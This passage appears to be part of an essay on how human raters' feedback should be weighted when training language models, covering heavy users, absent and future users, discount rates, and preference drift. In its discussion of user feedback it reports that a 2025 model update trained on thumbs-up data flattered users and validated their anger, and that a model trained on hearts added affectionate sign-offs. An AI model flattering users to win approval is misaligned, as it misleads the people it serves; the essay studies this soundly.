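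Less evidence exists about raters leaving the pool. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) note in *Opting In?* that people who consent to AI training may differ systematically from those who refuse. A developer that depends on consent could therefore lose some groups more than others, even if everyone who stays answers truthfully. Tax economists have many estimates of the elasticity $e$, but developers have no comparable figure for how raters react to weights.

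### Fixing the weights before the answers arrive

Until someone measures those reactions, weights that don't depend on raters' answers are safer. Under the random-rater rule of Wojtowicz and colleagues, raters do best by answering honestly even if they don't know their weights, as long as their answers can't change them. Using such weights in other training methods doesn't make those methods strategyproof, but it removes one reason to lie.

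A developer can confirm group membership during recruitment, before raters see any responses. It can assign prompts at random, so that raters can't concentrate their influence on the subjects they care about most. It can also divide each rater's weight equally among their comparisons. But if the developer removes raters who disagree with it, raters have an incentive to give the answers it expects in order to keep their influence.

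Some schemes deliberately let raters' answers affect their influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims for a rule that gives workers more long-term influence or payment for honest feedback than for misreporting. Rawat describes older methods that use payments to encourage honest answers even when nobody can immediately check them, though Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Weights that depend on raters' answers can work, but the developer needs to show that the particular rule rewards honesty.

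Welfare floors have the same weakness if they depend on reported losses. In the cruel-joke example, the floor let the model tell the joke 10% of the time. If the targets reported twice their real loss, the limit would fall to 5%. That might be a good outcome here, but people who merely found a joke annoying could exaggerate too. Developers could avoid this by basing floors on harms they can check independently.

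## How much should people who give no feedback count, including future users?

Someone who never rates a response has a data weight of zero, so the model would be the same if they didn't exist. They can still benefit from it if a rater happens to want the same things. In the framework of Wojtowicz and colleagues, an absent person with the same preferences as a rater gains exactly as much from the trained model as that rater does, and one with the opposite preferences loses as much as the rater gains.

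This affects current users whom nobody asks, people who are affected by a model they don't use, and future users.

### Users who are never asked

Developers typically train one reward model on a limited pool of raters and use it to serve billions of people, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out. Collecting feedback inside the product lets every user take part, but it gives more weight to those who use the product more.

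In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on "Love" reactions, the hearts that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's responses. They labelled each response 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. Someone who receives 50 responses a day therefore supplies, on average, 50 times as many labels as someone who receives one. Participants' average daily use ranged from about 1 minute to nearly 28 minutes in the randomised trial *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025).

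Influence also depends on how readily people react. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got a heart, and the hearts were concentrated in certain uses, such as bonding with the AI and personal writing. Someone who gets 50 responses a day and gives a heart to one in 100 produces 100 times as many hearts as someone who gets five and gives a heart to one in 1,000. A user who never gives hearts has the same label on every response, so nobody can tell from their data which responses they liked.

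People who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down tend to be very satisfied or very dissatisfied, according to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026). In its simulations, the plain average of the ratings was off from the system's true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A method that started with information about how clicks are skewed was off by 4 to 13 points.

Clicks can also be a poor measure of how much users benefit. When Meta put the most weight on predicted hearts, users gave 28% more of them in a live test, but the model's helpfulness and safety scores fell. When trained too heavily for hearts, the model added endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and the updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*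 (2025) says this data probably contributed. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

Some developers can learn from users who never rate anything. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, turns people's ordinary interactions with its Composer model into rewards. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this lets the company release a new version as often as every five hours. But the people who use Composer most still supply the most data.

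One argument for weighting people by use is that heavy users benefit from an improvement more often, so they account for more of the total gain across all responses. The argument is weaker when people use a model less because it serves them badly. In the benefits-form example, plain responses win 62.5% of the votes when newcomers make half the comparisons. If some newcomers leave and their share of comparisons falls below 32%, terse responses win, which gives the remaining newcomers more reason to leave. The developer can give every user equal total weight, but this doesn't help people who have already left. To count them, the developer would have to find them and ask what they prefer.

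Heavy use isn't always a sign of benefit. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that emotionally charged conversations were concentrated among a small group of heavy users. Weighting preferences by use would give this group a large influence on how the model talks to everyone.

### People affected by a model they don't use

Suppose a recruiter uses a model to summarise CVs and gains 0.5 units of welfare from a one-line summary instead of a full paragraph, because it saves time. The applicant loses 2 units because the line leaves out relevant experience. If the two count equally, the paragraph is better by 1.5 units, and it remains better as long as the applicant has more than 20% of the weight. But only recruiters give feedback in the product, and they choose the one-line summary 62% of the time. Giving some recruiters more weight than others wouldn't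 help the applicants if all the recruiters want the same thing.

Refusals raise the same problem. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since users seldom react well to being refused. Anyone the refusal protected was outside the conversation and couldn't give it a heart. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety score. They gave safety a weight of 0.3, helpfulness 0.7, and predicted hearts up to 0.3. The weights a developer picks therefore partly determine how much absent people count.

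A developer can ask some of these people directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues count everyone's gains over all the queries the finished model handles, including queries from other people. Job applicants could therefore rate summaries that only recruiters would request. If the affected people are hard to find or can't judge the response, the developer has to rely on written instructions or a welfare floor based on harms the developer can check.

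### Correcting for a change in who uses the model

Future users can't rate anything yet, but some of them will resemble people who can. Suppose a group makes up 10% of raters and the developer expects it to make up 30% of users. Dividing each group's expected share of users by its share of raters gives the data weights:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.10} = 3, \qquad \frac{0.70}{0.90} \approx 0.78$$

Each rater from the group gets a weight of 3, and every other rater gets 0.78. With 1,000 raters, these weights reduce the effective sample size to about 692.

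The corrected votes still don't reflect how much the choice matters to each user. If the group is the newcomers from the benefits-form example, the correction raises the plain response's share of the vote from 34% to 48%, so the terse response still wins. Yet newcomers, who are 30% of users, gain 4 units from the plain response while everyone else loses 1, for an average gain of $0.3 \times 4 - 0.7 \times 1 = 0.5$ units. Training a separate reward model for each group and weighting it by the group's expected share would avoid this problem.

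The forecast may also be wrong. If the group reaches only 15% of users, its weight should have been 1.5.

If a group has no raters, the formula divides by zero, and no weight can help because there are no ratings to multiply. This could happen with speakers of a language the product doesn't yet support. The developer has to collect some data from the group or from people likely to share its preferences.

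The correction also assumes that the group's future users will want what its current users want, but early adopters may differ from people who start later. For example, 75-year-olds who already use a chatbot every day may be more comfortable with technology than those who start in three years.

Even the same people can change their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. People changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. Some of this was surely noise. But the researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, and models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which random errors at a constant rate wouldn't cause. For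 people whose preferences were unstable, models trained on earlier answers got worse at predicting later ones.

Two weeks is too short to show how people's values change over years, but the study suggests that preferences can drift even while a single model is in use, and reweighting old comparisons can't correct for this.

### Discounting people for living later

Suppose a developer did know what future users would want. Should their gains count as much as those of present users? Economists compare gains at different dates with a discount rate, the rate at which the value of a future gain falls with each year of delay. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate, explains the standard formula, known as the Ramsey equation:

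$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here $r$ is the discount rate on what people consume. The first term, $\delta$, is the rate of pure time preference, which gives a person's utility less weight only because it comes later. The second term accounts for the possibility that people will be richer in the future. In it, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption, and $\eta$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, $\eta = 1$. In that case, if consumption grows by 2% a year for 50 years, people end up 2.7 times as rich, and an extra dollar adds only 37% as much to their utility as it did at the start.

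Only the first term treats a person as less important for living later. It gives someone's utility in $t$ years a weight of $e^{-\delta t}$:

| Rate of pure time preference | Weight after 2 years | Weight after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 78% |
| 1.5% | 97% | 47% |

Greaves lists a rate of 0.1% for the 2007 Stern Review of climate change and 1.5% for the British government's 2003 guidance. The UK government's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* describes the current British discount rate as 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and a separate 1% for risks such as catastrophe.

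The main argument for a zero discount rate on well-being is impartiality, since curing a headache seems equally good in any year. The economist Tyler Cowen added a second argument. In Greaves's illustration of it, Sarah could live in this century or the next, she would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else would be affected. A positive rate can rank the later life as worse, even though it is better for Sarah and worse for no one.

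Some philosophers and economists, by contrast, think it is acceptable for people to favour those close to them in time, as they favour friends and family. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under some plausible assumptions, giving later generations' welfare the same weight as their own would require people to save over two thirds of their income for those generations.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues surveyed philosophers and economists on this question in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*. The median rate of pure time preference was 0% among philosophers and 0.5% among economists, and zero was the most common answer in both groups. The philosophers' median is a rough guide because only 15 of the 29 who responded gave any numbers. Respondents who wanted a positive rate most often cited the risk that society won't survive to benefit.

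### Which reasons apply to a model that lasts two years?

Economists developed these arguments for policies that last decades, not for model training. If developers replace a model within a year or two, pure time preference hardly matters. Even at a rate of 1.5% a year, someone who starts using the model in two years would get 97% of the weight of someone who uses it today.

The argument from excessive sacrifice is also weak here. Arrow's figure is so high because savings grow over time and can make later generations much better off. Preparing a model for next year's users only makes some responses slightly less suitable for present users.

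Discounting future users' gains for wealth applies when a developer measures those gains in money. If it already measures everyone's gains in a common unit of utility, it has no reason to adjust for income again. Future users may also be poorer than present ones, if a product starts with well-off customers and then spreads, and the adjustment would then raise their weight.

The risk of extinction does have a close counterpart, because a model may be gone before a future user arrives. If it has a 50% chance of being replaced each year, someone who arrives in two years has a 25% chance of using it. A developer can therefore concentrate on people who will arrive soon without valuing later users less. It is better to estimate this chance directly than to hide it in a discount rate. Tarsney makes a similar objection to climate economics in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*,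 arguing that discount rates are at best a poor proxy for the considerations behind them.

Some effects last much longer than the model. A person who misunderstands a benefits form may lose income for years, and a rejected applicant may end up in a different career. The developer may train the next model on the same comparisons, or use the old model to score the new one's responses. A model can also change what people believe and want, and those people will rate its successors. For such effects, the choice between 0.1% and 1.5% could matter a great deal.

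### A jury that changes over time

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI had built a widely used system with their own values. Keeping it in use would have held back later moral change, a danger known as value lock-in. Full retraining whenever values change is expensive, so Freedman proposes updating a jury of learned preference models instead.

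The developer first learns a small set of scoring functions, called reward bases, that capture the main ways people differ. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of these functions. To respond, the language model writes several candidates, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. To update the jury, the developer asks new people a small number of questions and estimates only their weights on the existing functions.

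Freedman tested this on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The reward bases were six moral concerns, such as care, equality and respect for authority, and Freedman chose how much people in each century valued them. Models fitted to 20 comparisons per person ranked 86% to 91% of new response pairs correctly. Juries of 30 then voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

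When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury had equal numbers from each century, the rules agreed on only one of three questions. On gender equality and marriage, the most frequent winner under the Borda count and Copeland rule was the 20th-century jury's favourite, while under the other two rules it was the 16th-century jury's. How much each period counted therefore depended on the voting rule, even when each had the same number of jurors.

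How long should a juror serve? Freedman suggests keeping those recruited in the last $\omega$ periods. If the population's preferences move by at most $\delta$ per period (here a distance, unrelated to time preference), a juror recruited $j$ periods ago comes from a population at most $j\delta$ away from the present one. Averaging over the window limits the error from outdated jurors to

$$\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

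With monthly recruitment and a 12-month window, this is 5.5 months of change. A shorter window reduces it but leaves fewer jurors, so the jury represents the population less accurately.

The test shows that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, but the simulated people differed only along the six dimensions that the reward bases covered. If people began to disagree about something new, no weights on those bases could express it, and the error bound doesn't account for that. Each juror also has one ranking, so a juror with a lot at stake counts no more than one who barely cares. The jury changes only after new people have answered questions, so it can shorten the time that future users have a weight of zero, but it can't represent them in advance.

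### Preferences that models shape

So far, preferences have changed for reasons unrelated to the model. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study what happens if personal assistants also influence their users. Each assistant learns its user's values from past behaviour and pulls the user back towards them. Meanwhile, circumstances change, and the user gradually adapts. With $V$ for the user's values, $M$ for the assistant's picture of them, and $E$ for the values that best suit current circumstances, the equations are

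$$\dot V = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V-M)$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The assistant's influence is $\alpha$, the speed at which it updates its picture is $\lambda$, and the speed at which the user adapts is $w$. If circumstances change at a steady rate, the user ends up lagging behind them by a constant distance, which is

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}$$

times as large as it would be without the assistant's influence. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the lag is five times as large. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.4 brings it down to twice as large, so faster updating helps but doesn't remove the effect.

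In simulations, people with strongly influential assistants took longer to recover from a sudden change in circumstances. After an extreme change, they stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily, because each assistant still agreed with its user.

These results follow from assumed strengths of influence, not measured ones. Tomašev and colleagues cite some evidence that the influence exists. In one experiment, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months, which shows that influence can be good for people. The equations also treat any failure to follow $E$ as a loss, though the researchers accept that resisting a social change is sometimes morally necessary.

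A model can help create the preferences that later seem to justify it, which makes it hard for a developer to weight people fairly. Suppose a benefits office uses a terse model for a year, and newcomers then choose terse responses 73% of the time, as often as professionals do. They may have learned official language, or they may have given up on understanding the form and want to finish sooner. Their comparisons would be the same in either case. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects their agency or has shaped what they want.

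A developer could measure how models influence users' preferences by randomly assigning users to a plain or a terse model for some months, then asking both groups to compare the same responses. Any systematic difference between the groups would be due to the models. The developer would still have to decide which preferences to train on. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and expected future values. If newcomers used to prefer plain responses by 4 units and now prefer terse ones by 1, terse responses score higher only if the newcomers' present values get more than 80% of the weight.

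But a fixed split doesn't account for why the preferences changed. If newcomers have learned official language, plain responses would now waste their time. If they have given up, their earlier preference is probably the better guide. The office could find out which is true by testing whether they understand the terse responses, but no comparable test exists for a change in someone's moral or political views.
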